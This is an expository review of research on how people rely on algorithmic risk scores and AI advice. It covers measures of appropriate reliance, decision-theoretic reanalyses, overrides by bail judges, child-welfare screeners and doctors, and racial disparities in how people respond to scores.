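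In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features, but relative self-reliance was lower than without examples. A researcher who measured only relative AI reliance would have reported an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study did not detect a difference between the explanations' effects on adherence to right advice and to wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). If most advice is right, following more of it indiscriminately raises the overall rate.

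### Three views of the same decision

A review by Raees and Papangelis, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), found 22 experimental papers that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, and sorted their definitions into three views. The traditional view asks only whether the advice and the final decision were right. The appropriateness view is that of Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues, asks whether the technology's pull on the person did good or harm. Ten papers took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The three views describe the possible sequences of events like this:

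| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
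| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Papers are hard to compare because they label the same behavior differently. A judge who replaces her own wrong prediction with the score's correct one shows "appropriate" reliance in the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. A judge who makes the same mistake as the score is over-relying in the traditional view, while the appropriateness view has no category for her.

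The measures vary as much as the labels. Of the 22 papers, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 8 under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis argue for a consensus. The field has at least moved toward recording a first decision, which 20 of the papers did. Twenty papers also used lay participants, so little of this research shows how professionals behave.

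### Good reliance with a bad outcome

On all three views, whether reliance was right depends on how things turned out, which is a serious weakness when the views are applied to risk scores. Suppose a score puts a defendant's risk of arrest at 30%, and the judge, who has no better information, accepts the figure and releases him. If he is then arrested, the prediction gets a poor Brier score and the release counts as a mistake. Yet she was right to rely on the score, and she should do the same with the next defendant like him.

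Fok and Weld develop this objection in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation from an AI system. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under a definition based on outcomes, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

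They call this standard "outcome-graded reliance" and propose "strategy-graded reliance" instead. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person relies appropriately if she accepts the advice when she should *expect* it to be better than her own judgement, and rejects it otherwise. If she is right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, accepting its advice when she is unsure is appropriate even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

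A user can expect to do better than the more accurate of herself and the system only if she knows something about the particular case beyond their average accuracies. Fok and Weld give the example of a photographer who lets the camera set the exposure but takes over when there is snow, because she knows that snow causes the camera to misjudge it. The system's advice can also provide a clue. If a system rarely gives false alarms but often misses real dangers, its user can accept the alarms and scrutinise the cases where it raises none.

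People can learn when to rely on a score only if its errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which they can't. If all of a score's errors are random, the best policy is to follow it always or never, depending on whether the score or the person is more accurate on average.

People can struggle to adjust their reliance on an AI system even when its errors follow a simple pattern. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI systems, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants' reliance on the balanced system improved over time, but the imbalance disrupted their ability to adjust their reliance on the other system. A user who noticed the imbalance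 could have distrusted that system's dengue diagnoses and accepted its others. The study was small, and the participants were not doctors.

Green and Chen's test of calibrated reliance also graded by outcomes, because it compared the risk score's influence with the Brier score of each prediction. This is a weak test, as the invented score that puts 50 defendants at 10% and 50 at 50% shows. The score's 50% forecasts earn the same Brier score whatever happens. About four-fifths of the variation in Brier scores comes from which low-risk defendants happen to miss court, which no participant could know in advance. The remaining fifth comes from defendants at 50% being harder to predict than those at 10%, which does not show where the score had the greatest advantage over the participants.

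The clerk who copied every risk score would fail this test, although someone with no other information should copy every score. The test could also penalise good judgement. If a participant were especially bad at judging high-risk defendants and so relied on the score more for them, she would be relying more on forecasts with lower average Brier scores. The poor results of 2019 are therefore weak evidence that people relied on the score in the wrong cases. A better test would group defendants by facts that participants could see, measure how far the score outperformed unaided people in each group, and check whether the score influenced participants more where its advantage was greater.

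Grading by outcomes can also misidentify whether someone relied on a score too much or too little. The judge who made 73 right predictions out of 100 would have made 75 by always following the score, so in that sense she relied on it too little. But 21 of her 27 errors came from accepting the score when it was wrong, and only 6 from rejecting it when it was right, so by the common definition her main problem is over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in published experiments and offers a way to resolve it.

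### How much reliance, and in which cases

Their method compares a person with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the score's recommendation, knows how often each is right in cases like this one, and chooses the likelier. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *Baseline*: the result of always following whichever of the two is better on average.
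- *Benchmark*: the result of following whichever is likelier to be right in each case.
- *Performance*: the result the person actually got.
- *Restricted benchmark*: the best possible result for someone who follows the score exactly as often as the person did, but in the most suitable cases. (The paper's own term is "mis-reliant rational benchmark".)

Two kinds of loss follow:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

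discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − performance) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the score too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. "Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, which the other sections call resolution. Dividing each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline expresses it as a share of the most a person could add.

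Suppose a judge and a score disagree about 100 defendants. Seventy are ordinary cases, and 30 are unusual in some way that the judge can see and the formula can't:

| | Ordinary (70) | Unusual (30) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Judge right | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Always following the score gets 60 right, which is the baseline. The best rule is to follow it in the ordinary cases and override it in the unusual ones, which gets 52 + 22 = 74 right. That is the benchmark, and the appropriate reliance level is 70%. A judge who follows the score in a random 70% of cases has exactly this reliance level, but she can expect only

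0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54

She would have done better to follow the score every time. Someone who looked only at her reliance level would find nothing wrong. The two losses locate the problem:

| How the judge uses the score | Reliance level | Right | Restricted benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it in every case | 100% | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 70% | 70% | 54 | 74 | 0 | 1.43 |
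| Overrides it in half the unusual cases | 85% | 67 | 67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overrides it in all the unusual cases | 70% | 74 | 74 | 0 | 0 |

The judge who overrides in half of the unusual cases chooses well but overrides too rarely, and would benefit from encouragement to override more. The same encouragement would not help the judge who chooses at random, because she needs to learn to recognize unusual cases. If she makes 30 overrides, only 9 would fall on unusual cases at random, and she needs at least 16 to expect to beat the score alone.

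The last judge in the table would look flawed if measured by outcomes, even though no rule is better than hers. She follows the score in 18 cases where it turns out to be wrong and overrides it in 8 where it turns out to be right. Her relative AI reliance is 87% and her relative self-reliance is 55%.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in results rather than distance from the right reliance level, because that distance can mislead. If the judge and the score were equally accurate in every kind of case, any reliance level would give the same result. A judge with a reliance level of 20% would then do as well as one at 90%, and neither would improve by changing.

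### What the reanalysis found

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three earlier experiments, with different results in each.

In 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that simply following it, which is the baseline, beat their performance in every condition. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, so even a perfectly rational user would have gained little from people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone. Green and Chen's experiment probably had the same problem.

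In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested people on logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, meaning that people did not distinguish well enough between questions where they should have accepted the AI's answer and questions where they should not have, a problem that telling them to trust the AI less would not have addressed.

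The experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, also from 2021, is the closest to a court's use of risk scores. People read profiles of defendants and predicted whether the police would arrest them again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped people rely on the AI by closer to the right amount, but it doesn't seem to have helped them tell which of its predictions to accept.

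If that result holds more widely, Green and Chen's Update condition, which also asked people for a prediction first, would probably not make them better at spotting a score's errors.

### What a rational benchmark assumes

The reanalysis has a weakness that brings back part of the original problem. To calculate the benchmark, a researcher must know how often the person and the score are right in each kind of case. When every case is different, each kind contains only one case, so the benchmark assumes a decision-maker who knows in hindsight who was right each time. In the example of 100 disagreements, the benchmark would rise from 74 to 100, because one of the two is always right. The best judge in the table would then have a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.4 only because they could not predict chance outcomes.

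Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method, used for their main results, gives an upper limit. They also calculated a lower limit by grouping similar cases and checking the groups against data they had set aside, and report that it confirmed their conclusions. The direction of their findings is therefore more reliable than the size of the losses, especially for rearrests, where chance affects the outcome more than it does in logic questions.

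Even a correct benchmark sets a standard few people could meet. The rational decision-maker knows that the score is right in 52 of 70 ordinary cases and 8 of 30 unusual ones, whereas a real judge would have to learn this from late and incomplete outcomes. A large discrimination loss therefore shows that someone with better information could have used the score better, but doesn't show that the judge was careless. Guo and colleagues point out that the loss can also arise from misjudging either the score's chance of being right or her own. Publishing the score's record for different kinds of defendant would help her judge the score, and showing her her own record would help her judge herself.

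The method applies only to a choice between two answers. If the judge's own estimate is 20%, the score is 40% and she settles on 33%, she has followed neither, so the framework can't classify her decision. The formula for the best weight covers such cases, but it has no equivalent of the two losses. Guo and colleagues leave extending the method to numerical predictions for later work. They also assume that a person forms her own view before considering the advice. The measured reliance level is hard to interpret if she ignores the score or adopts it without thinking about the case.

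Finally, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is, because the benchmark is the best result on a chosen scale. The example counted all errors equally. Suppose in all 100 disagreements the score favours release and the judge favours bail the defendant can't pay. In the 30 unusual cases, following the score would lead to 22 missed court dates, and overriding it would keep 8 people in jail who would have come to court. If a county considers needless jail three times as bad as a missed court date, overriding does 24 units of harm and following does 22. The appropriate reliance level then rises from 70% to 100%, although neither the judge nor the score has become more accurate.

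## How judges, child-welfare screeners and doctors override scores

Judges, child-welfare screeners and doctors often override risk scores. Unlike the lay people in most experiments on reliance, they usually know facts that the score leaves out. It is hard to tell whether they override scores in the right cases, because records show what they decided but seldom why.

### Three readings of an override

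The county's rule might recommend cash bail for the 21-year-old man whose new-arrest score was 5 out of 6, and the judge might release him on a signed promise instead. Her decision may be an error, for instance if she read too much into his polite manner. She may have private information, meaning a relevant fact that the score leaves out, such as a place in a residential treatment programme that starts tomorrow. Or she may have a different aim, if she agrees that he is likely to be arrested again but thinks that jail would do someone so young more harm than the risk justifies.

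*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, points out that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system, and gives deterrence and retribution as examples of other aims. It also suggests that we may want judges to override a rule when the data contain errors or the case is unusual.

Outcomes can help to separate the three readings. Suppose judges release 40 people whom the score puts at a 50% risk of arrest. If the judges used private information to pick out safer people, the police will arrest far fewer than 20 of them. The police will arrest about 20 if the judges relied on irrelevant impressions, or if they knew the odds and were being merciful. To tell those last two apart, a researcher has to know what the judges were trying to achieve.

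### Bail judges against the score

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared New York judges' bail decisions with those a machine-learning model would have made. The judges did not have the model's predictions, so they were not overriding them. The study is evidence about how judges and the model each perform alone, and does not show what judges would do if they had the score.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

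A judge may have made some of those overrides only because she accepts more or less risk than the city does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions with what would have happened if she had released the same number of defendants, starting with those with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 miss court or are arrested. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, she would have done better by following the score's ranking. A judge who ranks defendants as the score does would get the same results as the score in this comparison, even if she is stricter or more lenient than the city.

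The comparison requires an estimate of how people the judge jailed would have behaved if released. Cases in this city go to judges largely at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extend the line to the point where a judge would release everybody.

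The results were poor for most judges:

- On average, judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.
- About 90% of judges did worse than the score.
- About 69% did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 41% to 97%.
- About 10% did better than the score.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or had a new arrest. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everybody. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 9% among the jailed defendants, lower than among those released. The estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%,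 but even that would be only modestly higher than the rate among released defendants.

### Error, knowledge or mercy in the city's courts

By law, the city's bail judges must consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so different aims are a less likely explanation for their apparent errors. Judges may still have other aims. A judge who cares mainly about violence, for example, might look inaccurate only because the main measure also counts missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for missed court dates alone, arrests alone, violent arrests alone, and offences weighted by their cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the score.

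They also compared judges with the score within groups of defendants, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A judge who shows mercy to young defendants may look inaccurate when all ages are mixed, because she releases risky young people and jails safer older ones. But this preference can't explain a bad ranking among young defendants alone. In every group they examined, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the score. Mercy could still explain some overrides if it depended on something else, such as whether the defendant had small children at home.

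The remaining explanations are error and private information. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more accurate and a less accurate group, and trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the score uses. The two groups used those facts in much the same way. But the more accurate judges made better decisions than the model predicted for them, and the less accurate judges made worse ones. Whatever the model missed, which would include private information, seems to have helped the first group and hurt the second.

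Part of this contrast may be luck. The researchers used the same outcomes to form the groups and to test them, so a judge whose released defendants happened to behave well would land in the more accurate group and then appear to beat her imitation. But luck can't explain all of it. The researchers also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When the earlier half predicted that a judge would do 1 point worse than the score, she did 0.69 points worse on average in the later half.

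The less accurate judges seem to have made two kinds of error. They were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They also overreacted to shocking events. After they handled the case of a person arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the other group's hardly changed. Usually a different judge had released the person, and the arrest revealed almost nothing about the next defendants.

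The more accurate judges may also owe some of their success to the conditions they set for release. Among defendants with the same score, they were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 percentage points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision reduces missed court dates, the defendants they released would do better even if these judges were no better at predicting who was risky.

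Courts would find it hard to identify the more accurate judges from their backgrounds. A judge's years of experience, political party, possession of a law degree and rate of overriding the score did not predict membership in the more accurate group. Former police officers were less likely to be in that group, but this was the only clear result for the several characteristics examined, so it could be due to chance.

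### Why Dane County came out differently

In the Dane County trial, the judge made fewer errors than following the PSA's recommendations would have produced, the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city. Yet judges in the two places overrode the recommendations at almost the same rates. By the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues give, the Dane County judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, compared with 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. A county therefore cannot tell from its override rate alone whether its judges' overrides reduce errors or add to them.

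The affidavit and the lawyers gave the Dane County judge more information than judges had in the mid-Atlantic city. Those judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended, so they had fewer chances to learn a decisive fact.

The studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, but the judge set it in only 25%. The trial therefore does not show that the judge ranked defendants better than the PSA's points would have if they had also been used to set cash bail in 25% of cases.

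Whether the recommendation was too harsh depends on the county's aims. In their first analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendation might be unnecessarily severe unless the county gives enough weight to preventing new crime. Someone who gives this very high weight could accept the extra bail, and would then count some of the judge's lenient overrides as errors.

Seeing the PSA seems to have changed which defendants got cash bail more than how often the judge set it. The judge set cash bail in 25% of cases without the PSA and 26% with it, but followed the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown the PSA. Since the error rate stayed the same, the judge's shifts toward the recommendation probably introduced about as many mistakes as they corrected.

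Raji and Liu point out that only one judge took part in Ben-Michael and colleagues' study. If the mid-Atlantic study had followed only one judge, from the best tenth, it would also have made human discretion look successful. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and like the PSA, it did worse than the judge.

### Mercy in Virginia and blame in Kentucky

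Angelova and colleagues warn that their method does not suit sentencing, because judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once when they sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies, illustrates the problem. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and the public safety gains that the designers had expected did not appear.

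Private information probably doesn't explain the general pattern of leniency toward young defendants, because judges know a defendant's age and the formula includes it. Judges may have made an error by doubting that young people reoffend as often as the score implied. Or they may have accepted the score but shown mercy because they considered youth a reason for a shorter sentence. The sentences alone can't show which. A researcher could ask judges to estimate the risk before sentencing. If they rated young defendants' risk as high as the score did and still gave them less time, the leniency would reflect the judges' aims rather than a mistake about risk.

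Whether the judges were right to override the score depends on what sentencing was meant to achieve. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a paper on judges' resistance to risk scores, young people in Virginia would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the score. If the purpose was to keep the people most likely to reoffend in prison, the judges undermined it, but if the state also wanted sentences to reflect how blameworthy a person is, they may have been doing their job. The paper also notes that Virginia's judges differed widely in how well they understood the score and how closely they followed it, so they probably didn't all have the same motive.

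Judges frequently override recommendations to release, according to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky among its evidence. Green describes these overrides as typically detrimental because they inflate detention rates. That is a good argument against them if the score was meant to increase releases. But a detention rate does not show whether judges detained the wrong people. Testing that would require a comparison like the one in the mid-Atlantic city.

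The economist Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not, and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. Better prediction cannot explain the change, because the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant.

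Albright suggests that a recommendation can shield a judge from some of the blame for a mistake. If she releases a man who then commits a crime, she can point to the recommendation only if she followed it. She might therefore follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong just to avoid blame, a motive that is harder to defend than mercy. Her record of overrides would then understate how often she disagrees.

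### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test overrides in an unusual way. Screeners at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will later be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call. If the placement score is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

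Later, the county discovered that its system had been giving the model wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out calls the law required the county to investigate.

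The screeners did use the score. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different calls. Among those with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the score when it was wrong:

| Score on the screen | Correct score | Calls investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | higher than shown | almost 60% |
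| 11 to 15 | the same or lower | about 30% |
| Flagged for a supervisor | all flagged calls | 66% |
| Flagged for a supervisor | should not have been flagged | 57% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the screeners knew something useful beyond the score. They saw similar scores for both sets of families, so if they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated both at the same rate. A general aim, such as caution about young children, probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would have had to affect mainly the families whose scores were too low. The visits also supported the screeners' choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this band whose scores were too low, and for 15% of the other investigated families in the band.

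Screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A family whose score was too low had a worse history than its score reflected, and the screener could read that history in the county's records. Someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of those families. The evidence does show that misleadingly low scores did not stop screeners from acting on what they could see in the records.

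Screeners did less well when a score was too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated families with an overstated score much like families with a correct one. At the top, they still investigated 57% of the families that the system had flagged by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analysed the data again in a second paper with the same title and found a slight automation bias in cases that needed a supervisor's approval. Some of this may reflect reluctance to ask the supervisor rather than trust in the score.

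The study is hard to compare with the studies of courts. It measured screeners' decisions against the correct score, whereas the court studies measured judges' decisions against what defendants later did. The screeners' advantage also came from seeing correct records where the model's data were damaged, so they may be no better than bail judges at improving on a score calculated from correct data. Nobody visited the families reported in calls that were turned away, so the number of children the screeners missed is unknown.

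De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did so well because they heard the call, could search the records, and had learned the job before there was a score. People hired later may not have the same habit of checking. An earlier study by Bushway and colleagues suggests that professionals do not catch every kind of mistake. In Maryland, human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount those that were too harsh, but for violent offences they followed those that were too lenient.

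### Doctors and admissions officers

De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast diagnosis, where people could in principle find out the truth, with predictions about what someone will do. A radiologist and an AI system that disagree about a scan are usually answering the same question, so mercy is not a reason for the disagreement and there is less doubt about why the doctor overrode the system.

In 2023 Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions to radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the case. Average accuracy may not have improved because the radiologists ignored the AI, or because they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong. A researcher would have to examine the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed to distinguish these explanations.

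Aims can also differ when a doctor chooses a treatment. Angelova and colleagues also describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a doctor may know something that nobody measured, such as a patient's fear of a particular drug. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. A guideline is not a risk score, but overriding either one raises the question of whether the person has a good reason to depart from it.

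College admissions officers choose a class to meet several competing goals, and no later event proves that an applicant should have been admitted, so there is no correct answer to compare their decisions with. Lee and colleagues therefore asked only whether officers' decisions depended on the score they happened to see.

Researchers built two models for a selective American university, using the same kinds of facts but slightly different years of past applications. Each model scored an applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the admissions officer saw only one model's score, chosen at random. The officers were not told that the models disagreed, so the experiment did not test how people respond when told that a score is uncertain.

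On average, receiving the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. This is reassuring for applicants, because an arbitrary choice of model did not decide their future. But it doesn't show that the officers used the scores well, since they could have been relying on better information or ignoring a useful score. The models were also trained on the university's own past decisions, so the scores may have given experienced officers little new information.

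### Professionals and lay people

Professionals have mostly moved only a little toward a score's recommendation. The studies measured this movement in different ways:

| Who decided | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge | the judge saw the PSA | agreement with it rose by 5.6 points |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | the recommendation switched from release to detain | the release rate fell by 14 points |
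| Allegheny screeners | the county introduced the score | investigations of the highest-risk calls rose by 13 points |
| Admissions officers | the score was the more favourable of two | no meaningful change |

Without the PSA, the Dane County judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in 30.1% of cases. Providing the PSA reduced this by an estimated 5.6 points, which suggests that the judge followed it in roughly 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, with a margin of error from about 6% to 32%. In the experiment by He and colleagues, lay people answering logic questions switched to the AI's answer in 32% to 53% of disagreements. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the judge seems to have been harder to persuade.

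Resisting a score this way helps only when the person's own judgment is more accurate than the score. Green and Chen's participants had almost no extra facts, so they would have done better by giving the score more weight. The Dane County judge had extra facts and did better than the recommendation. The mid-Atlantic judges also had some extra facts, but most would have done better by ignoring those facts.

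Green argues that lay people and judges both override algorithms badly. He appears to be right about the average bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city. He acknowledges the hotline screeners as an exception, although he also cites a 2020 study by Kiani and colleagues in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The most accurate tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges are a more important exception, because they seem to have improved on a score that was working properly.

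A court that wanted to give discretion only to its best judges would struggle to identify them. The mid-Atlantic judges averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to tell reliably which judges outperformed the score.

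## Bias in how people use a score

A judge who overrides a score in a sensible share of cases may still do so more readily for some groups than for others. Complaints about bias in this area refer to three different things:

- *Bias in the score*: the score is systematically wrong about a group, for example because it overstates the group's risk.
- *Bias in the response*: people use the same score differently depending on the group of the person they are judging. This is disparate interaction.
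- *Disparity in decisions*: members of one group end up in jail, under investigation or without a loan more often than members of another.

A biased score, biased use of a score and a disparity in decisions can each occur without the others. A biased score doesn't affect decisions if everybody ignores it, and a disparity in decisions may reflect a real difference in risk.

### How an accurate score can widen a gap

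Suppose a judge would put a black defendant and a white defendant each at a 30% risk of missing court. A score that is equally accurate for both groups puts each of them at 50%. With the influences from the 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, her predictions become:

black defendant: 30% + 0.50 × 20 points = 40%

white defendant: 30% + 0.12 × 20 points = 32.4%

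The score has created a gap of 7.6 points between the two defendants, where there was none before. If the judge sets bail for risks above 35%, only the black defendant faces bail, though neither would have faced it without the score.

Checking accuracy by group would not reveal the problem. If 50% is the correct prediction for both defendants, the judge's prediction is now 10 points too low for the black defendant and 17.6 points too low for the white defendant. The score has therefore improved her accuracy more for the black defendant. The black defendant is still worse off, because only the white defendant keeps most of the benefit of the judge's original underestimate.

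The same difference in influence would favour the black defendant if the score were lower than the judge's own estimate. With a score of 10%, her predictions would be 20% for him and 27.6% for the white defendant. The overall effect on a group therefore depends on how often the score raises predictions and how often it lowers them.

A gap can also widen when people apply the same rule to everyone. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Suppose only very high scores change decisions, and 20% of calls about one group and 10% of calls about another receive such a score. The score will then change twice the share of decisions about the first group as about the second,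 even though the workers treat equal scores equally. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the high scores are right.

### When is the score itself biased?

People disagree about this partly because a score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Take the invented score that puts people at either 10% or 50%, and suppose that it is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 100 defendants. The judge sets bail for everyone at 50%:

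| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| Defendants at 50% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Would come to court if released | 70 | 82 |
| Would come to court but face bail | 25 | 10 |
| Share of reliable people who face bail | 36% | 12% |

The score doesn't overstate anyone's risk, since half of the people with a 50% score in each group would miss court. But a reliable member of Group A is three times as likely to face bail as a reliable member of Group B, because more people in Group A have the higher score.

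Journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classified as higher risk. Critics replied that black defendants more often have high scores partly because they more often have prior arrests, which help to predict reoffending.

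In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject that defence. Using methods meant to separate causes from correlations, they conclude that race causes higher scores, and that models like COMPAS add to the bias already in the data. They also object to treating arrests as a measure of crime. This is a good objection, but it is a problem for both sides, because without knowing who offends, researchers can't establish how far a score overstates a group's risk of crime, as opposed to its risk of arrest.

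### What lay people did with the same score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested the response separately from the score. They recruited 554 people online in June 2018, and each estimated the risk that 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Some participants saw a risk score and some did not. The score was well calibrated, and it improved predictions about both races by a similar amount, taking people about 59% of the way from unaided accuracy to the accuracy of the score alone. But people responded to it differently:

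| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was above the unaided prediction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence when the score was below it | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Predictions higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Predictions lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |
| Average departure from the score | +2.4 points | −0.2 points |

The difference in influence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. Its practical effect was small. When the score was above the unaided prediction, it raised predictions by an average of 7.7 points for black defendants and 6.4 points for white defendants. An extra 1.3 points would change a decision only for someone already close to the threshold, though across thousands of cases some defendants would be that close.

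The average departure from the score probably measures the size of the problem better than the score's influence does. Influence is less stable because small gaps between the score and the unaided prediction can distort it. The difference in influence grew from 0.14 in this experiment to 0.38 in the matching condition of the next one, while the difference in average departure hardly changed, from 2.6 points to 2.3.

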